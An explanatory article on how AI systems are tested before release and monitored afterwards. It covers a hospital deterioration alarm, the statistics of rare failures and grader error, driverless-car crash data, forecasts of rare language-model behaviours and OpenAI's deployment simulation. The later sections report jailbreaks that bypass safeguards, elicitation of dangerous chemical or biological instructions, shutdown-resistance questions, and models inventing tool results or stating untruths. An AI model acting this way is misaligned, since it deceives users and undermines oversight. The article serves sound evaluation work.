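# Monitoring and testing AI systems to limit failures: the technical, domain and organisational knowledge required

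## What testing and monitoring involve, and what counts as a failure

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) test it before release and monitor it afterwards to prevent failures, or at least to find them early and repair them. Pre-deployment testing measures how a system behaves before anyone relies on it, and post-deployment monitoring measures its behaviour and effects while people are using it. Both require statistics and software engineering, as well as people who know the field where the system is used and people who understand how staff behave around a machine. An alarm that warns hospital staff when a patient is getting worse is a simple example that involves most of these elements.

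In autumn 2020 St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto began using CHARTwatch, a program that predicts which patients on its general medicine ward will die or need intensive care. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. Every hour a script pulls each patient's age, sex, laboratory results and vital signs from the hospital's databases. A statistical model turns these into a risk score, which the program uses to class the patient as high, medium or low risk. When a patient is high risk, the program sends a message to phones that the ward's doctors and the charge nurse (the nurse who runs the shift) carry day and night. Staff then follow an agreed care plan, which includes measuring vital signs every four hours. Charge nurses also get an email twice a day, which they use to assign more experienced nurses to the sickest patients.

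The model is the component that turns an input into an output. In CHARTwatch, it is a set of equations that turns measurements into a score. The AI system is the model together with everything through which people use it, which in CHARTwatch includes the scripts, the phones, the care plan and the nurses. The same distinction applies to chatbots. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute, cautions that a model with a high score on a public benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) may still fail once a company has added its own data, filters and tools.

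Benefits also come from the whole system. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports that non-palliative deaths fell from 2.1% of patients before the alarm to 1.6% with it, and puts the reduction in unanticipated deaths at 26%. The comparison was not randomised, and the second period was during the COVID-19 pandemic, so other changes on the ward may explain part of the fall. Any benefit from the alarm depended on a senior clinician coming to the bedside and nurses checking on the patient every hour or two.

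A failure is an output, action or effect that does not meet the requirements of the system's use, whether or not the software reports an error. CHARTwatch was offline for 52.5 hours over 584 days, so it ran 99.6% of the time, but this high uptime does not show whether its scores were right. The hospital's training records included a body temperature of 6,932 °C, an obvious data entry error. A wrong value inside the normal range is harder to spot because the model accepts it and returns a score that looks like any other.

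### Counting the errors

Finding out whether a system's decisions are getting worse requires counting its mistakes. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) trained models on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 and applied them, unchanged, to patients from 2017–2019. One task was to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with an alarm whenever the estimated risk passed 10%. They presented the results in terms of an imagined group of 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis.

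| | Patients of 2008–2010 | Patients of 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, alarm | 7 | 6 |
| Sepsis, no alarm (missed case) | 4 | 5 |
| No sepsis, alarm (false alarm) | 25 | 32 |
| No sepsis, no alarm | 64 | 57 |

Sensitivity, the share of real cases that the detector catches, was 7 of 11 for the earlier patients and 6 of 11 for the later ones. (The published rates are 0.65 and 0.57; the differences come from rounding to whole patients.) Specificity, the share of patients without the condition for whom no alarm sounds, fell from 64 of 89 to 57 of 89. Positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 7 in 32 (22%) to 6 in 38 (16%).

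Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. If only 2 patients in 100 developed sepsis and the detector kept its original sensitivity and specificity, it would catch 1.3 cases on average and raise about 27 false alarms, so about one alarm in 22 would be correct. A hospital's alarms can therefore become less likely to be correct even when the model's sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

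A fourth measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), needs no alarm threshold. It is calculated from every pair of one patient with sepsis and one without, which makes 11 × 89 = 979 pairs in this group. AUROC is the share of pairs in which the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Of the four outcomes that Guo and colleagues tried to predict, sepsis showed the largest drop in AUROC, up to 0.09, so the table is closer to a bad case than a typical one.

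AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a serious fault can leave it unchanged. If every risk estimate were halved, the order would stay the same, but many patients would drop below the 10% line and their alarms would disappear. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) reports a related problem in four AI systems in use at one large healthcare organisation, where nobody had changed the models or the thresholds. One of them predicts deterioration, much as CHARTwatch does. Its AUROC was 0.82 before release, 0.81 in the first six months of use and 0.78 after that. Over the same periods, its calibration slope, which compares estimated risks with what happened to patients, fell from 1.01 to 0.88 to 0.71. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that the estimates are too extreme, with high risks set too high and low risks too low. Anyone watching AUROC alone would have noticed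 almost nothing for the first six months. Kopanitsa calls this "silent performance degradation". A common cause is drift, a change over time in the inputs or in their relation to the correct output. The four systems show that performance can degrade without any error message, but a sample from one organisation cannot show how often this happens.

### From requirements to repair

Testing and monitoring begin by turning the knowledge of the people who will use the system or be affected by its results into requirements that a tester can check. At St. Michael's, the developers asked patients, clinicians and hospital leaders what they would most want to know in advance. Clinicians recommended no more than about two false alerts for each true one, and the team chose a threshold that gave a positive predictive value of 40% on past data, slightly stricter than that ratio. In use, the figure was 27%,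 or nearly three false alerts per true one. The ward received only two or three alerts a day for some 84 patients, which may be why staff could tolerate the shortfall. Whether the shortfall counts as a failure depends on whether the ratio was a requirement or only a hope, and a team does better to decide that before it has results to defend.

Testers use realistic cases to check the system against its requirements, and they produce error rates, a list of faults and a decision about release. After testing a system on past records, a hospital can run a silent trial, which *artificial intelligence in context* (2025) defines as connecting the system to real operations without affecting patient care. The CHARTwatch team started one in November 2019. During the trial, the hospital changed its test for troponin, a protein that signals heart damage, and the programmers had to rescale the new values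 before the model could use them. The team also discovered that the connections to the databases of medications and nurses' notes were unreliable. It dropped both inputs and found no loss of performance.

How long a silent trial should last depends on how often the outcome occurs and how far ahead the model predicts, according to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, which covers 75 articles from 2015 to 2025, reports that researchers vary widely in how they describe and justify these trials, and that there are no formal guidelines for running them.

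A staged release gives the tested system to a few trained users first, which shows how they use it while a mistake can affect only a few patients. The CHARTwatch alarm went to two of the ward's seven medical teams in August 2020 and reached everyone by 20 October. The project team also prepared for breakdowns. If a data extract failed, the program could use one up to three hours old, and staff would get prewritten emails when the alarm went down and when it was back.

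Monitoring then tracks scores, patient outcomes and staff actions over time so that someone can compare the trends with the requirements. At St. Michael's, a committee of doctors, nurses and data specialists tracked sensitivity, positive predictive value, daily alerts, outcomes in each risk group and vital-sign checks after each alert. It met weekly at first, then monthly once the system had settled.

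When a monitored figure changes, someone has to find the cause. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, asks hospital staff to distinguish drift and mismatched data from misuse that the interface makes likely, and from organisational causes such as workload or poor training. These causes can be hard to tell apart. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts from a widely used commercial sepsis model as COVID-19 arrived. Three weeks before the first case, 9% of patients triggered an alert each day; three weeks after it, 21% did. The rise does not necessarily mean the model had failed, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker on average. The study did not measure accuracy. But the total number of alerts also rose by 43% while the number of patients fell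 by 35%, so staff had more alerts to handle whether or not the alerts were correct. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them.

A pause is one of several remedies. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists recalibrating the system (correcting its risk estimates), retraining it on newer data, restricting its use and withdrawing it, with the choice depending on the risk. Applying a remedy is the last step and follows a diagnosis. The system is either switched off or changed, and a changed system needs testing again. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI in the study of tissue samples, recommends setting warning and stop thresholds in advance, keeping a plan for returning to the previous version, and considering retraining only after someone has found the cause. CHARTwatch illustrates the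 danger of retraining too readily. When staff rescue a patient after an alert, the records show a high-risk patient who did well, and a model retrained on those records may learn that such patients are safe. Some repairs don't change the model. In March 2022, after complaints that a few patients were setting off very many alerts, the CHARTwatch team silenced all alerts after a patient's fifth.

### The NIST definition and its six categories

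Outside medicine, the terms are less settled. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4), defines "post-deployment" as the period after a system enters "at least partial working operation". It defines "monitoring" as any type of measurement, continuous or not. This covers the system and whatever interacts with it directly, but not wider matters such as how many firms are adopting AI. By this definition, post-deployment monitoring of CHARTwatch began with the first two teams, well before the full launch. A silent trial is harder to classify, because the system runs on live data but nobody acts on the results.

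Rao and colleagues derived six categories of monitoring from three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The table gives a hypothetical hospital alarm failure for each category.

| Category | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The model misses more of the patients who develop sepsis |
| Operations | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | A database connection drops and the hourly scores stop |
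| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and its output of high quality? | Alerts arrive without a reason, and nurses stop reading them |
| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | An intruder alters the laboratory values that the model reads |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | The hospital sends records to a supplier that may not lawfully hold them |
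| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Many hospitals use one model that underrates risk in the same group of patients, who get treatment late everywhere |

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. For example, nurses may ignore alerts because the wording is poor or because the model has started to raise false ones, and a hospital that monitors only one of these causes may fix the wrong thing. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published papers, which Rao and colleagues think may mean that researchers have neglected them.

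### Three questions for three kinds of expert

Whether the input data has changed is a technical question that a statistician can often answer before patient outcomes are known. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) built a detector that compares new hospital data with old without using records of who died. They tried it on the records of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. At one hospital it detected changes in how often doctors ordered two blood tests. Those changes were accompanied by a 0.12 fall in the AUROC of a model that predicts death for patients with respiratory disease. At two other hospitals the laboratory moved to a more sensitive troponin test, and the detector found no shift, although the CHARTwatch programmers had to correct for the same kind of change. The two results do not contradict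 each other, because the models and data differ, but a detector that finds no shift is weak evidence that a measurement still means what it used to mean.

It takes a clinician to judge whether an alert leads to the right treatment, because comparing data sets cannot settle that question. Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals built many of their sepsis routines around bacterial infection, so even a correct alert could prompt an unsuitable response in a patient with COVID-19, which is a viral disease. CHARTwatch sends the palliative care team a daily list of patients newly at high risk. This raises a similar question, because transfer to intensive care is right for some of these patients but would only make dying harder for others.

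Whether anyone acts on an alarm depends on how people and organisations behave, and Rao and colleagues count competitive pressure and paperwork among the obstacles to monitoring itself. At St. Michael's, staff made the expected vital-sign checks after 65% of alerts in the first months and after 74% in the winter of 2021–22. Pou-Prom and colleagues took these figures from routine records, which they acknowledge lack clinical context. A manager cannot tell from a count of temperature readings whether a nurse came because of the alert or was already on the way, so someone has to go to the ward and ask.

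## How many tests it takes to find a rare failure

The sepsis model's errors were common enough to show up among a hundred patients. Some of the failures that worry developers most, such as a chatbot recommending a fatal dose of a medicine, are thousands of times rarer. A test of a few thousand inputs will usually produce no such failure, so developers need to know how much they can conclude from a clean result.

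Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, independently of other uses. It passes one test with probability 1 − p and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If it passes all n, the largest plausible p is, by convention, the value that gives such a run a 5% chance, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so after n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than the bound, more than 95% of runs of n tests would contain at least one failure.

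A failure that happens once in 100,000 uses has a 97% chance of not appearing in a run of 3,000 tests. A clean result from that run shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times the true rate. If people use the system ten million times a day, it will fail this way about 100 times a day.

| Tests, all clean | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 | Upper bound that the run supports |
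|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 97% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 74% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 37% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 300,000 | 5% | 1 in 100,000 |

Even 100,000 tests miss the failure more than a third of the time. If one failure appears in n tests, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n. The same arithmetic limits deployment simulation, in which a developer replays past conversations with a new model. It also limits clinical trials that are large enough to measure a common benefit but too small to measure how often a rare harm occurs.

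### What the formula takes for granted

Test sets often contain many versions of the same question. A set of 3,000 tests might consist of 100 questions, each worded 30 ways. If the model treats every wording of a question alike, the tester has in effect run only 100 tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. In practice, rewording sometimes changes the answer, so the correct bound lies between the two, and the tester has to estimate where.

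The test inputs may also differ from those in real use. Suppose that 1% of users write in a language that the test set lacks, and that the system fails once in every 1,000 uses in that language and never in any other. The overall failure rate is again 1 in 100,000, but the developer will never find these failures with this test set, however many tests they run.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce 99 safe answers and then a harmful one. The formula still works for the average failure rate if the tester draws each input at random from real use and runs it once, but a single safe answer does not show that the input is safe. Running 3,000 inputs ten times each gives 30,000 outputs and a much better picture of those inputs, but no information about the inputs the tester left out.

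A test run without failures is also evidence only about the version tested. Strictly, any change to the model, its instructions or its filters resets the count of failure-free tests to zero. Engineers may have good reasons to think that a small change does not affect most behaviour, but those reasons need to be checked separately.

### When the grader makes mistakes

All of this assumes that testers recognise a failure when they see one. Nobody can read 300,000 outputs carefully, so developers often use an automated grader, a model instructed to judge another model's outputs. When failures are rare, even a grader with a low error rate can make more mistakes than there are real failures.

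Suppose that 35 in 100,000 outputs are failures, and that the grader catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable outputs. Among 100,000 outputs, it will flag about 32 of the 35 failures and about 1,000 of the 99,965 acceptable outputs, so only about 3% of its flags are correct. Hospital alarms are likewise less often correct when the condition they detect is rarer. Treating the share of outputs flagged as the failure rate would give an estimate of about 1%, some thirty times too high.

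The tester can correct for this if the grader's error rates are known. Write q for the share of outputs that the grader flags, s for its sensitivity and f for its false-alarm rate. The flags come from real failures and from acceptable outputs, so q = s × p + f × (1 − p). Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

With q = 1.0312%, f = 1% and s = 90%, this returns the right answer, 35 in 100,000.

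Because q and f are almost equal, a small error in f produces a large error in the difference. If the tester believed that f was 0.9% instead of 1%, the formula would give 147 failures per 100,000, four times the true number. With f at 1.1%, it would give a negative number. To estimate a false-alarm rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, people would have to check the grader's verdicts on about 38,000 acceptable outputs. Estimating it to within 0.01 points would take 3.8 million. Even if f were known exactly, chance variation in the number of flags would give the estimate from 100,000 outputs a standard error of about 36 per 100,000, as large as the failure rate itself.

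Such a grader works better as a filter. People read the thousand or so flagged outputs, confirm about 32 failures, and divide that count by the grader's sensitivity to allow for the failures it missed. False alarms still take time to read but no longer distort the estimate, and its standard error falls to about 6 per 100,000. This method still requires a good figure for sensitivity, which is hard to get because someone must first collect enough real failures to measure it. It also requires readers who can tell a failure from an acceptable answer.

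### Flight software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered programs that control aircraft and nuclear reactors. These programs were usually required to have a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. Butler and Finelli started from the same formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, for the chance of at least one failure in n inputs. A system that just meets the strictest requirement on a ten-hour mission runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails. Seeing one failure would take over a million years with a single copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

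Butler and Finelli also asked whether developers could avoid the wait by fixing faults as they appeared and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after its programmers removed one bug, and on 0.08% after they removed six. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the twenty-third bug alone would take about 340,000 years. All these calculations assume that p stays constant, and Butler and Finelli note that a changing p would require even more testing. They add that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it.

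Most AI developers have an easier task than the designers of flight controls. They rarely need a failure rate as low as one in a billion, and they can run thousands of copies of a chatbot at once, so the main difficulties with 300,000 tests are paying for them and checking the answers. Cars on public roads, however, can't be tested faster than real time, and the most serious failures, fatal crashes, are very rare. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were safe. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015.

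A record with no failures requires the fewest test miles. The table gives the miles Kalra and Paddock calculated for three standards of proof, all at 95% confidence.

| What the driving must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
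| A rate 20% below human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The test distance required depends heavily on how much better the cars are, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Showing that a fleet causes 5% fewer deaths would take 215 billion miles. Larger differences can be shown in far fewer miles.

By the end of June 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death (about 3, compared with about 58). Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap of that size. But Waymo acknowledges that it does not yet have enough miles to compare deaths alone. At the 2013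 national rate, about three people would have died over that distance, so even no deaths at all would be very weak evidence of an improvement.

Independent researchers have found a smaller but still large advantage for Waymo. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, described in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough that a person would normally have reported them to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the study had few miles of data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

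These figures depend on judgements about what counts as a crash. Companies must report scrapes that a private driver would ignore, so the IIHS researchers read the reports of 736 crashes from several companies and judged that only 22% would have been reported to the police. Their study, *Rise of the machines*, says in its abstract that reading reports one by one is unsustainable as fleets grow, and limits its results to the vehicles studied. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates. Quartz (2026) also notes that Waymo's cars keep to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, and that much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners.

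Waymo's total also combines many versions of its software. The safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Derek Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that Kalra and Paddock assume an unchanged system in an unchanged pattern of use. Waymo argues that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each part to compare. That is true, and it means the mileage record is good evidence about the service over several years but weaker evidence about a recent update. Waymo relies on separate tests to check new releases before they go on the road.

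### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A pass-or-fail result does not show how likely an input was to draw out a harmful answer. An input with a one-in-a-million chance of doing so and one with a one-in-fifty chance will both probably pass a single test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences in probability to estimate what will happen in a deployment far larger than the test. Most of them work at Anthropic, whose Claude models they studied.

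They measure each input's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's output will show the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is one particular sentence, they can calculate this directly from the probabilities the model gives to each word. Otherwise they run the input many times and count how often the behaviour appears. They then take the ten highest values in the test set. With 1,000 inputs, these ten show how bad the worst 1 in 100 and the worst 1 in 1,000 inputs are, and from them they try to predict the worst 1 in 100,000.

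To do that, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts that for many kinds of data the highest scores follow an approximately straight line, ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of inputs that score at least ψ. This pattern is called a Gumbel tail. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten points and extend the line. On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of inputs multiplies −ln p by the same factor, which is 0.8 in the table's invented example.

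| Worst input among | −ln p | Chance of the behaviour per run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.4 | 1 in 600 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 5.1 | 1 in 170 |

The same line gives a forecast for the whole deployment. The chance of at least one failure is 1 minus the product of every input's chance of passing. If all inputs had the same p, this would be 1 − (1 − p)^n again. Jones and colleagues found that the total risk can be high even when no single input is very dangerous, because many small chances add up.

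For their main experiment, they had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with what happened in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The Gumbel method's forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but its average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

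A smaller experiment came closer to real misuse. The researchers repeatedly sent 10,000 requests to Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted the answers that contained a key term from working instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. They also tested it on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being switched off, under 100,000 sets of instructions. Its forecasts of the highest probability of such behaviour were off by 0.05 on average, but a model's choice between two written options may be a poor guide to what it does when it can act freely.

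The method depends on the test inputs coming from the same source as the real ones. Jones and colleagues did not study cases where they differ, and they acknowledge that attackers change their requests in response to the model. The line is also fitted to ten points, so an unusual test set can change its slope, and a small set may not reach far enough into the tail for the straight line to apply. They checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, since checking them at full scale would mean generating millions or billions of requests. Butler and Finelli's difficulty applies here in a milder form, because forecasts are harder to test the further they extend. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during deployment, when real requests are available and the line does not have to be extended as far.

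Later work has mostly built on the method or proposed alternatives, and has done less to test it at larger scale. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful queries to forecast the worst risks in the other 70%, and reports a reliable match. But it forecast from about 2,300 queries to 5,400, while Jones and colleagues often forecast to a hundred times the size of their test set. The queries were also 25 paraphrases each of 309 originals. If the random split separated paraphrases of the same original, as the description suggests, most of the queries being forecast had close variants among those used to make the forecast.

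The paper's main contribution is to use importance sampling to measure each query's risk, which takes less computation. The tester draws outputs from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then weights each output to undo the effect of the alteration. If the altered model produces a certain harmful answer once in 10 runs and the original once in 100,000, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. A thousand runs then give about 100 examples, where the original model would probably have given none. The estimate can still be wrong if the altered model rarely produces some kind of failure that the original does produce. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original model. They pause it partway through its answers and shift the remaining runs towards the unfinished answers that seem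 most likely to end in a failure. In their experiments, this gave more reliable estimates than ordinary sampling for the same effort.

Both techniques measure a rate with fewer tests, but neither shows whether the straight line holds beyond the data. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives some reason for caution. It examines a related method that fits a curve to results above a severity threshold and uses the curve's shape to judge how quickly extreme results become rarer. The paper argues that these shape estimates are fragile and proposes checks to catch false positives. It does not test Jones and colleagues' forecasts, which use a different score, but those forecasts also depend on the shape of a tail with few observations.

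*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) starts from the Gumbel method and tries to train the model so that its highest risk scores are easier to predict. It uses extrapolation rather than importance sampling because importance sampling relies on causing many failures during the test, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe.

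## Testing a model on realistic inputs before release

Forecasting rare failures requires test inputs that resemble real use, but most established tests use other inputs, such as exam questions, attacks, or messages that caused trouble in the past. These tests can show that a failure is possible, but they seldom show how often it will happen. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, prepared by more than a hundred experts, concludes that current tests often fail to predict real-world performance, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*.

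### Benchmarks, red teaming and difficult prompts

Benchmarks are good for ranking models. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rates the new Chinese model's overall capabilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. That rating helps a company choose between the two models, but it doesn't measure how often either one would give the company's customers a harmful answer.

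In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail. This produces examples of failures and a measure of the effort needed to find them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that its testers needed minutes to find one for one generation of models and several hours for the next, and that they could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested. The extra hours make an attacker's work harder, but how often the safeguards will fail in use also depends on how many people attack them, which a red team cannot measure.

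OpenAI also keeps sets of "Challenging Prompts", real user messages that led earlier models to misbehave. The table shows how closely failure rates on these prompts match those in real use for GPT-5.2 and its successor, GPT-5.4. The figures come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026).

| Type of disallowed content | Failures on difficult prompts, GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | Failures per 100,000 replies in real use, GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 |
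|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 3.9% → 6.7% | 88.7 → 110.2 |
| Hate | 2.1% → 5.7% | 17.8 → 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% → 2.9% | 24.9 → 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0.0% | 13.2 → 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8 → 4.6 |

Failures are far more common on the difficult prompts than in real use, as expected, but the ratio between the two rates varies. GPT-5.4 had a perfect score on the difficult prompts about non-violent wrongdoing but failed about as often in real use as GPT-5.2. On extremism, neither model failed any of the difficult prompts, yet the failure rate in real use rose more than fivefold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Choosing prompts that an older model failed also biases the comparison, since a new model can do well on them simply because it fails on different prompts.

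### Replaying past conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI propose testing a new model on an ordinary sample of what users recently wrote. They call this five-step method deployment simulation.

1. They draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one they keep the conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply. If someone had exchanged three messages with GPT-5.2 about a tax form, GPT-5.4 would answer the third, with the earlier exchange in view.
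3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. The team adds any new kinds to its list and freezes the instructions for the automated graders, one set for each kind. The share of replies that a grader flags becomes the forecast for real use.
5. After release, the same graders examine real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the results with the forecast.

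Freezing the graders prevents the team from changing its definition of a failure once it knows the outcome. But it also means the graders' mistakes affect both the forecast and the measured rate. If a grader misses half of all failures before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate even though both are half the true rate.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. Eleven involved harmful content, including content that encourages unhealthy emotional dependence. The others were mostly forms of misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what developers and users want, such as inventing the results of a web search.

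The team left out a good deal of traffic: Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, software that calls the model directly, the coding agent Codex, business accounts, OpenAI staff, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Some of these omissions protect privacy, but they limit the forecasts to ordinary ChatGPT conversations. A law firm that regularly uploads contracts would learn little from them about its own failure rate.

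Each simulation also stops after one reply, so a problem that builds up over a long exchange can appear only if the old conversation already contains the build-up. The team tried simulating several turns but saw no meaningful improvement in early experiments. Having another model play the user, as some medical tests do with simulated patients, would replace real messages with invented ones.

### How accurate the forecasts were

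The simplest use of a forecast is to predict whether a problem will get better or worse. Across three releases and nine kinds of harmful content, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Of the five cases that only deployment simulation got right, three involved extremism, where the difficult prompts never produced a failure and so could not show a direction, and two involved violent wrongdoing. Both methods missed a rise in sexual content with GPT-5.2.

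The score of 12 out of 13 somewhat overstates how well the simulation would guide a developer, who does not know before release which rates will change by 1.5 times. The developer does know the size of the change that the simulation forecasts. In the published figures, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 cases, and the direction was right in 10 of them. Over all 27 cases, including those where almost nothing changed, forecasts based on the simulation had the right direction 20 times and those based on the difficult prompts 16 times.

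Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be about 7 or 15. The worst errors were much larger. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies, next to the previous model's rates.

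| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating as fact something its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as though it had searched for information. The forecast for this behaviour was too low by a factor of 21, whereas assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2 would have given an error of about a factor of three.

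The simulation's forecasts were not clearly better than the assumption of no change. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p against the K failures that graders found in N real replies, using the negative log-likelihood, −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]. A lower score means that the forecast gave the real result a higher probability. The simulation scored better than "no change" in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and there was no statistically significant advantage (p-value = 0.66).

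Three behaviours determined that result, because the score gives most weight to common failures and large errors. Per 100,000 replies, the simulation did worse than the "no change" forecast by about 100 points on untrue statements and 57 on calculator hacking, but better by 97 on tool results. It lost only about 5 more points across the other 17 categories combined. The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where they changed less. It seems most useful for warning of large changes, and a team that expects a minor update to behave like the last version may do just as well with last month's figures.

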